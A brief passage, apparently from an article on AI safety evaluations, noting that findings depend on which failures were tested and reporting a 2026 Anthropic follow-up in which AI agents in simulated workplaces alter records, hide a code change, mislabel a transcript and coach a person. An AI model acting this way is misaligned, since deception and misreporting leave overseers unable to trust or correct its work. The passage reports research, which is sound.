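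These results all depend on which failures the researchers thought to test. After Anthropic made progress on blackmail, a 2026 follow-up on its Alignment Science blog covered a wider range of simulated workplaces. It describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf.
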